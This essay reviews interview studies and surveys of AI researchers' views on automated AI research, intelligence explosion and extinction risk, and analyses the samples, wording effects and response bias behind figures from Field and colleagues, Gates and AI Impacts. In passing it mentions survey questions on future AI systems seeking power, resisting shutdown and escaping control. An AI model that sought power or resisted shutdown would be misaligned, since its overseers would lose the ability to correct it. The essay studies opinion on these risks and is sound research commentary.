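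Field and colleagues give the figure of 20 in the abstract, but in the text of the results section they write only that most participants saw serious risks. Other claims in the abstract don't quite match the results either. The abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, but the researchers found it in only six transcripts. It also reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced systems for internal use. In the results, only ten of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal, and another six gave mixed answers. The abstract may use a broader category, but because the researchers don't explain how they counted the abstract's figure of 20, it is best treated as approximate.

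Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Field and colleagues write that all but one accepted the possibility of autonomous improvement, so one of the two may have considered it possible in principle but unrealistic. In his later article, Field writes that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible." They mostly agreed that it was possible, but 16 expressed doubt that the improvements would compound.

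### How people can fear automation and doubt an explosion

At least 11 of the 25 participants must have both called automated research a leading risk and doubted explosive growth, since 20 held the first view and 16 the second. These views are compatible because even a temporary speedup could be dangerous. If automation tripled the pace of progress and the pace never rose again, a law that took three years to pass would still arrive after nine years' worth of progress at the old rate.

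The participants' technical doubts were mostly about what would limit such a speedup. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Two participants thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

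Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found the same distinction in interviews with eight researchers and engineers. All eight expected AI to automate the coding and debugging in their work first, but they disagreed about the pace. Two thought AI agents would turn plain-language instructions into working experiments within five years. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic limit. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

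Some simple arithmetic shows why even fast automation of coding might not lead to an explosion. If engineering takes up a share *s* of researchers' time and AI does all of it instantly, the whole process can become at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

times faster, provided the remaining work takes as long as before. Some of Owen's participants described their time in ways that suggested AI could take over about half of it by passing two example tests, one on implementing an experiment and one on debugging. That would at most double the pace of their work. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over 90 percent, including much of the planning and interpretation that Owen's participants considered hardest to automate.

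Computing power was another common reason for doubt, and 11 of the 25 participants in 2025 discussed it as a possible limit. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson had asked about this in March 2024, in five interviews with current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the results. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster, replaced every employee at their company. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labor, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. They thought overall progress might become only 2 to 20 times faster, mostly because the company would still have to wait for experiments to run, and one said there was already a backlog.

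Three of the five estimated how long three years' worth of normal progress would take, and how long ten years' worth would. The difference between the two estimates shows whether they expected the speedup to grow or fade.

| Researcher | Time for the first 3 years' worth of progress | Time for the next 7 years' worth | Implied change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 to 3 years | From 1.5 times normal to about 2.3–3.5 times |
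| 4 | About 4 months | About 3 to 4 years | From 10 times normal to about 2–2.6 times |
| 5 | 1 year | 1 year at most | From 3 times normal to at least 7 times |

Researcher 4 expected rapid gains that would soon run out, rather than an explosion. But by the same estimate, a decade of progress would take only three or four years, so someone with this forecast could consistently worry that society would fail to keep up. All five researchers were very uncertain, and their estimates are better evidence of how they reasoned than of what will happen.

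Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the disagreement using the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures whether the workforce of AI researchers grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI has fully automated research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would favor an explosion if nothing else limited progress. But they find mixed evidence on whether computing power would limit it. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. The question about computing power that 11 participants raised was therefore still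 open a year later.

By September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that research staff at leading AI companies were delegating core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegated all their coding. So far, the more cautious forecasts about coding have proved less accurate, and Owen's two most optimistic participants look closest to right about engineering, at least at those companies. Chan and colleagues also cite early evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. This weakens the objection that AI can't judge ideas, but choosing the direction of a whole field would require much more than sometimes making better predictions.

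### Company and university researchers

Most researchers at frontier companies thought there was a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Every company participant reported regular discussions of the subject at work, and some said leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about automated research.

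Some participants did not fit this pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one company researcher expected gradual change and criticized the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement. Field and colleagues write that the participants with little concern about the risks were largely academics. But 20 of the 25 participants named automated research as a leading risk, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. Academics and company researchers probably disagreed more about how easy automation would be than about whether it would be dangerous.

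The groups were also small. Suppose six of the seven company researchers saw a clear path, compared with four of the nine academics. If the two groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time. The groups differed in seniority too, since more than half of the academics were PhD students and all the company participants were research scientists. Still, the participants noticed a difference between the two cultures and offered several explanations.

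Some company researchers pointed to their own experience of rapid progress. One said that people inside the companies remembered what systems could do two and four years earlier, along with all the arguments against further progress that had "turned out to be false." This experience is relevant evidence, especially if company staff see new models months before the public. It supports a forecast of continued progress better than one of self-sustaining progress, because a company can progress rapidly for several years without any feedback loop. Experience inside a company can also raise doubts, as it did for the researcher in Forethought's study who already had to wait for experiments to run.

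Private information may not be essential to the optimistic view either. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that the components for automating the engineering side of AI development are already in place. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he relies mainly on published papers and released products, which academics can also examine, though his job may affect how he interprets them. Seeing progress from the inside also may not be enough to make researchers optimistic, since the four former company researchers had mixed views about the path to automation. However, they may have left before the most impressive advances, or because they disagreed with their colleagues.

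Selection is a simpler explanation. Participants said that strong believers in the technology often leave universities for AI companies, and Field adds that the companies offer huge salaries and research budgets. These moves could produce the entire split without anyone changing their mind, and selection isn't evidence that either side is right. Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they can't separate selection from the effect of working at a company. To do that, they would need to interview researchers about automation before those researchers changed jobs and again a year or two later.

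More skeptical participants suggested that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. A company that seems close to automating research can raise more money, so its public forecasts deserve some suspicion. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert forecasting panel whose median member expected much less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those leaders have the most to gain from optimism, but they also have better information and probably believed in the technology to begin with.

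Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for what employees say anonymously, because an unnamed researcher can't attract investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the fear was marketing. In a post included in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. This is only one person's account, but it fits the anonymous interviews. People can also come to believe a claim sincerely because their pay and their colleagues' approval depend on it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her statements because the company pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article.

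Academics also have incentives to be skeptical. A professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of academic culture, where a person who doesn't criticize seems not to know enough. Peer review rewards people for finding faults, and the field has a long history of broken promises. That history is a good reason to demand strong evidence for any claim of imminent transformation, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a particular forecast. Academics who dismiss automation only because earlier predictions failed may miss it when a prediction comes true. But habit can't explain all of the academics' doubts, because the PhD student's argument about rare, valuable ideas was a specific technical objection.

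Another PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot," but that people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A company researcher, speaking from outside academia, said that academics couldn't talk about such things without losing funding or something similar. Neither described a specific case of someone losing a grant or job. In 2022, Hobbhahn's listeners had raised similar career concerns about safety work.

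Fear of ridicule explains academics' silence better than it explains their disbelief. An academic who privately expected an explosion could say so in an anonymous interview, yet the academics still expressed more doubt. The fear could affect their beliefs indirectly, since people who never discuss an argument with colleagues have less chance to develop or correct it. If so, academic views may change quickly once the subject becomes respectable. A leading machine learning conference held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. The university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote together because they agreed the subject was serious, so the paper can't show what most academics think, but junior researchers who raise the subject can now point to eminent researchers who take it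 seriously.

The professional risks may have fallen at companies too. According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement after the interviews, warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research. Signing probably took little courage at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement. The signatures are therefore better evidence that many staff shared the concern than that they felt free to criticize their employers.

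### China and Europe

Participants also reported differences between countries, though Field and colleagues call this evidence limited and speculative. A professor at a Chinese university said that when he raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on the social media platform Weibo, people thought it was impossible or years away. He described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and making money. However, Weibo users are not necessarily researchers, and a company can focus on products while some of its staff expect much more from AI.

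Several people with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described more skepticism there than in Silicon Valley. Since the leading companies in the study are mostly American, this difference could reflect the split between companies and universities rather than region. Comparing German and American academics, or people in the London and San Francisco offices of one company, would help separate the effect of region from that of workplace.

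Later evidence from the Nordic countries suggests that European researchers don't share a single view. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to give an estimate. The poll was about catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether respondents expected AI to automate research.

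### How far recruitment inflates the 20 of 25

Field and colleagues looked for people who had already thought about automated research. This was a sensible way to collect well-developed arguments, but it makes the figure of 20 out of 25 a poor estimate of how many AI researchers rank the risk so highly. People seldom write papers about a danger they consider trivial, and even critics of the intelligence explosion usually think the idea deserves an answer.

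The ten participants who came through networks may have raised the figure further, because some of those connections came from the AI safety program that funded the study. But they can't account for most of it, because even if all ten were among the 20, ten of the other 15 participants (67 percent) must also have named automated research as a leading risk. The more serious problem is that the interviewers had also found most of those 15 through work related to the subject.

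Another 157 people were invited but not interviewed. Some were probably busy, while others may have thought the topic silly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, warns that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than their peers. The 80 percent figure therefore tells us little even about the people on the original list. Under the extreme assumption that everyone who did not take part would have rejected the claim, the 20 would be only 11 percent of those invited.

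The interview itself may have added to the effect. Participants had spent much of the conversation discussing automated research before the interviewer asked how worrying it was compared with other AI risks. Some had just heard a summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year. A researcher who had spent the same time discussing surveillance or autonomous weapons might have ranked the risks differently. Field and colleagues could have asked participants to list their main concerns before mentioning automation.

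Recruitment could also have widened the split between company and university researchers. The published participant list gives each person's type of employer but not how the interviewers found them. If most company researchers came through safety networks and most academics through workshops, part of the split would come from that difference in recruitment. But the interviewers asked for people who disagreed, so the network participants could instead have been unusually skeptical, and the direction of this bias is uncertain.

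Neither Owen nor Leibowich and colleagues asked interviewees to rank the risk, so their smaller studies don't provide an independent check on the 20 of 25. Owen also recruited partly through existing connections, but he looked for experience in machine learning rather than views on an explosion, and only two of his eight participants expected extensive automation within five years. Leibowich and colleagues found all five interviewees through their own networks and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

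The closest counterpart from later in 2026 is a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The series shows that some company researchers will voice these fears publicly under their own names, but it is no better than Field and colleagues' study for estimating how many share them.

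## Why these findings differ from the headline survey numbers

The figures newspapers quote most often come from much larger samples than any of the interview studies. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading machine learning venues four times since 2016. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Yet more than half of Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment argument, and 77 percent of Field's respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The same person could consistently give all of these answers, mainly because the questions were so different.

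### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey ran from June to August and had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round, which covered six venues and had 2,778 respondents. About 17 percent of the people contacted replied in 2022, and 15 percent in 2023.

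The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10 percent). The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

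In 2023, each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The loss-of-control version asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one.

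| Version | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | People, 2022 | People, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | – | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

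By December 2024 the median for the general version had doubled to 10 percent, according to Portfolio, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of 1,489 people gave an answer of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The medians and shares Grace and colleagues published for 2023 imply that between 44 and 48 percent of people gave at least 10 percent that year. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median can double when only a few more people in every hundred choose 10.

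### Reactions to Russell's argument

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to react to a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 version of the alignment problem. Russell argued that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Gates presented a similar alignment argument, and Russell's own *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which makes this argument, was one of the texts that Gates and Burns tested.

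In the 2023 survey, 41 percent of respondents called the alignment problem very important, and another 13 percent put it among the most important problems in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Gates found a similar pattern in the interviews, where most of the people who accepted the alignment argument weren't interested in working on it.

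The combined 54 percent is close to the 58 percent of Gates's interviewees who accepted the argument, but they measure different things. A researcher could think Russell had identified a real but minor problem, which would count as acceptance in an interview but not as "very important" in the survey. Another could call the problem very important because it makes products unreliable, without expecting a catastrophe. Still, the survey shows that a large sample took the argument seriously without an interviewer answering their objections.

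The 2023 survey also included a question that roughly corresponds to the instrumental incentives argument. Grace and colleagues asked approximately 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Eighty-two percent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. This fits Gates's impression that interviewees resisted the shutdown argument more than the alignment argument. However, someone who expects AGI after 2043 could accept both arguments and still doubt that AI systems will seek power by then.

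Respondents also judged a version of the intelligence explosion argument in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 could have given the same answer, since someone with serious technical doubts may still put the chance near 50 percent.

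### The figures side by side

A survey from University College London appears to show much less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers contacted through papers on a preprint site. They answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk.

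| Result | What it measures | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (55 of 95) | Called the alignment argument valid at some point in an interview | Gates's interviewees | February–March 2022 |
| 36% | Agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | NLP authors | May–June 2022 |
| 54% | Called Russell's problem very important or among the field's most important | Conference authors, AI Impacts | October 2023 |
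| 77% | Agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field's respondents | Published 2025 |
| Median of 5% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, general version | Conference authors, AI Impacts | October 2023 |
| Median of 10% | The same probability | Conference authors, AI Impacts | December 2024 |
| 3% | Named existential risk as their greatest worry | O’Donovan and colleagues' respondents | June–July 2024 |

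Most of these figures are shares of people, but the medians are probabilities. Nearly every driver would agree that a crash could kill them but put the chance of that happening this year far below 1 percent. The 77 percent and the 5 percent can differ for the same reason.

An invented researcher shows how this works. Suppose she develops software for medical scans. She gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving this century, a 50 percent chance of being misaligned if it arrives, and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it is misaligned. Her probability of extinction by this route is

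0.60 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.03

or 3 percent. She can honestly tell Gates that the alignment argument is valid, because she thinks misalignment is as likely as not and sometimes deadly. She can agree with the NLP statement, because a 3 percent risk is plausible, and with Field's, because 3 percent is a lot when everyone might die. But when AI Impacts asks for a number, she writes 3, which is below the median. She therefore raises the three agreement figures and adds to the evidence that researchers think extinction is unlikely.

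She also has no obvious reason to change her research topic. She may think that other people are better at alignment research, that nobody can do much until the design of AGI is clearer, or that her scans will save more lives. If asked for her greatest worry, she might name misinformation, which she considers almost certain to do harm.

Much of the possible disagreement is about the chance that misaligned AGI would cause extinction, which Gates's three core questions did not ask about. Two researchers could agree that there is a 30 percent chance of misaligned AGI, but if one thinks it would cause extinction 10 percent of the time and the other thinks 60 percent, their overall estimates of extinction risk are 3 percent and 18 percent. Gates would have recorded the same answers from both.

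### How wording moved the answers

The NLP survey used the word "plausible", which is ambiguous. Asking for a probability avoids that ambiguity, but AI Impacts found that small changes in wording also affected answers to probability questions.

Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI advances, so a consistent person can't consider it more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet in 2023, the people asked about loss of control gave a mean probability 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked about AI advances in general. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may have helped people imagine how extinction could happen. Hobbhahn had a similar reason for explaining how a system might escape control before he mentioned extinction.

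The answers also depended on the question format. Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They defined it as "unaided machines" doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents then divided 100 percent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. They gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. This is surprising, because assuming that HLMI exists should make extinction more likely. People probably give each outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 percent among several than when they consider extinction on its own.

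The question format also affects predictions about AGI. The 2023 forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do every human occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that they were still 56 years apart in the 2024 round, at 2042 and 2098. Some respondents in 2023 gave the year by which HLMI had a certain probability, while others gave the probability of HLMI by a certain year. The even-chance date was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

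The way AI Impacts combined its survey forecasts helps to explain why they differ from the answers in Gates's interviews. Gates and AI Impacts both approached NeurIPS and ICML authors in the first eight months of 2022. Only 23 of Gates's 97 interviewees ever gave a date for AGI within 50 years, but AI Impacts' respondents collectively gave HLMI an even chance by 2060, 38 years away. AI Impacts collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fitted a gamma distribution to them and averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution always reaches 100 percent eventually, so it cannot represent "never," the only answer that 21 of Gates's interviewees gave. And if someone thinks AGI will probably take a century but might take 20 years, an interviewer may record only the century, whereas the average of the curves includes the chance of an early arrival.

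O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of describing a risk. Their own question lets people choose the subject, but people may then mention another worry instead of existential risk. Even the most common category, malicious use, got only 10.6 percent. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4 percent, so a person who wrote about losing control of AI might not be among the 3 percent counted under existential risk.

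AI Impacts' own respondents also ranked other problems higher. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83 percent thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. The sample with a median extinction estimate of 10 percent probably would not have put extinction at the top of a list of worries either. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence about what researchers worry about most, but the 3 percent does not measure how many consider existential risk serious.

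### Numbers produced on the spot

Most researchers have no estimate of extinction risk ready when they receive a survey. They spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey, and many have hardly thought about the subject before. Their answers may depend heavily on the numbers in front of them.

Grace and colleagues cite research by Karger and colleagues in which some college graduates saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the usual way. If researchers are anywhere near as sensitive to how a question is asked, a median of 5 percent is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

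AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think that researchers are less sensitive. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels they must enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also chose numbers well above 10 percent, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a tiny chance. And if careful thought shrinks the estimate, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines should have given much lower numbers than people who hadn't. Their numbers were instead similar or somewhat higher.

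These replies make it unlikely that most researchers privately consider the risk negligible, but they don't show that anyone can distinguish a 3 percent risk from an 8 percent risk. Interviews avoid this problem by asking for reasons instead of probabilities, but they don't show how much weight a person gives each reason.

### Answers that change in conversation

Gates's interviewees could change their minds after hearing a reply to their objections, but AI Impacts' respondents got no reply to theirs, even when they read Russell's argument.

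A change of mind that looks large in an interview can also barely change a probability estimate. Suppose the researcher in the example initially puts the chance of misalignment at only 20 percent, and Gates persuades her that it is 50 percent. In the interview study, she moves from rejecting the argument to accepting it. Her estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 1.2 to 3 percent, but the survey median doesn't change because both numbers are below 5 percent. Gates could have persuaded dozens of people in this way without affecting the headline number.

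### Misuse and what counts as a disaster

The alignment argument leaves out misuse, but the general extinction question covers extinction from anything that AI advances might cause. If the researcher in the example adds 2 percent for terrorists who use AI to engineer a virus, she should answer 5 percent, which was the 2023 median. A colleague who rejects the alignment argument and fears only terrorists could also answer 5 percent.

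Concern about misuse probably explains some individual answers, but it doesn't easily explain the headline numbers, because the question about loss of control excludes most misuse and still got higher answers than the general question.

The outcome is also broader than newspaper summaries suggest. "Disempowerment" could include a permanent dictatorship, or a world where people survive but AI makes all the important decisions. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about disasters other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability people gave. Calling the result a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone therefore overstates what respondents said.

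### What a low response rate permits

If a fraction *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *s* of those give a certain answer, then the share of everyone invited who would give that answer must be between

*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't reply would have given the answer, and the upper limit that all of them would have.

| Result | Share who replied | Share giving the answer | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
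|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, at least 10% (version with the lowest share) | 15% | 41% | 6% | 91% |
| AI Impacts 2024, at least 10% | 10% | 51% | 5% | 95% |
| NLP survey, catastrophe plausible | 5% of the target group | 36% | 2% | 97% |
| London survey, existential risk the greatest worry | 4% | 3% | 0.1% | 96% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited. Their results include 4,260 people, or 4 percent of those invited.

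The extremes in this table are implausible, but they show that a large sample doesn't fix a low response rate. The Harvard audience shows how strongly self-selection can affect results. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts' general one, yet the median answer before the talk was about 50 percent. Differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap from AI Impacts' result, but much of it must come from who chooses to attend a talk about human extinction.

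A more useful calculation asks how much likelier worried people would have to be to reply. If they are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share of worried people is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

In the 2023 survey, 41 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. If worried people were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 26 percent, and if they were three times as likely, 19 percent. For the true share to be 5 percent, they would have to be 13 times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe.

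The median is much less secure. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 percent. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, fewer than half of the invited researchers would have given such an answer, and the true median would be below 5 percent. Response rates of about 17 percent among the more worried half and 13 percent among the less worried half would be enough. An even smaller difference would be enough to put the true median below the 2024 median of 10 percent.

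### Whether respondents resemble the people who didn't reply

AI Impacts took several steps to avoid such differences. It wrote to every author it could find contact details for and offered $50. Its 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress," without mentioning risk. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few of them can have left in protest at the extinction questions. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of the pages they could see did not mention extinction.

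The team also looked up the available details of many people who hadn't replied. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but women replied at about 66 percent of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher extinction estimates, so their lower response rate would have made researchers look slightly less worried.

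Similar demographics don't show similar opinions, because a worried researcher and a relaxed one may have the same job, country and degree. The gender result also shows that response rates can differ by more than a factor of 1.4, which would be enough to lower the median.

A better defense is that AI Impacts checked the people least likely to have replied out of concern. Among those who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median extinction estimate was also 5 percent. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest, so AI safety specialists can't have produced the median by themselves. But mildly uneasy people may still have been a little more willing to reply than people who find the subject silly.

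Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Scientific American suggested that the 2023 survey leaned toward alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The evidence supports the claim that a substantial minority of conference authors put the risk at 10 percent or more, but it is too weak to establish whether the typical author's answer is 2, 5 or 10 percent.

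### The date

Gates's interviews and the 2022 AI Impacts round both came before ChatGPT, so timing can't explain why their results differ. The 2023 round came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its respondents expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those in the previous round, but the median extinction estimates stayed the same. On a separate question, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. News about what AI can do seems to have changed researchers' timelines faster than their estimates of the danger.

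Support for safety research has been high since at least 2019. That year, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from leading machine learning conferences, and a large majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Grace and colleagues found the same view among 70 percent of respondents in 2023, and the figure was 72 percent in 2024. Their definition of safety research covered interpretability and policy as well as existential risk, so researchers could agree for very different reasons.

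Opinions about the route to AGI may be less settled. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026, 52 percent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 percent thought AGI already existed. The poll's definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, is easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

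Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article about the poll, also reports that 30 percent of respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term. Nearly 40 percent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, compared with 34 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 round who preferred slower progress worldwide. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the poll included only 103 people and has a margin of error of more than 9 percentage points.
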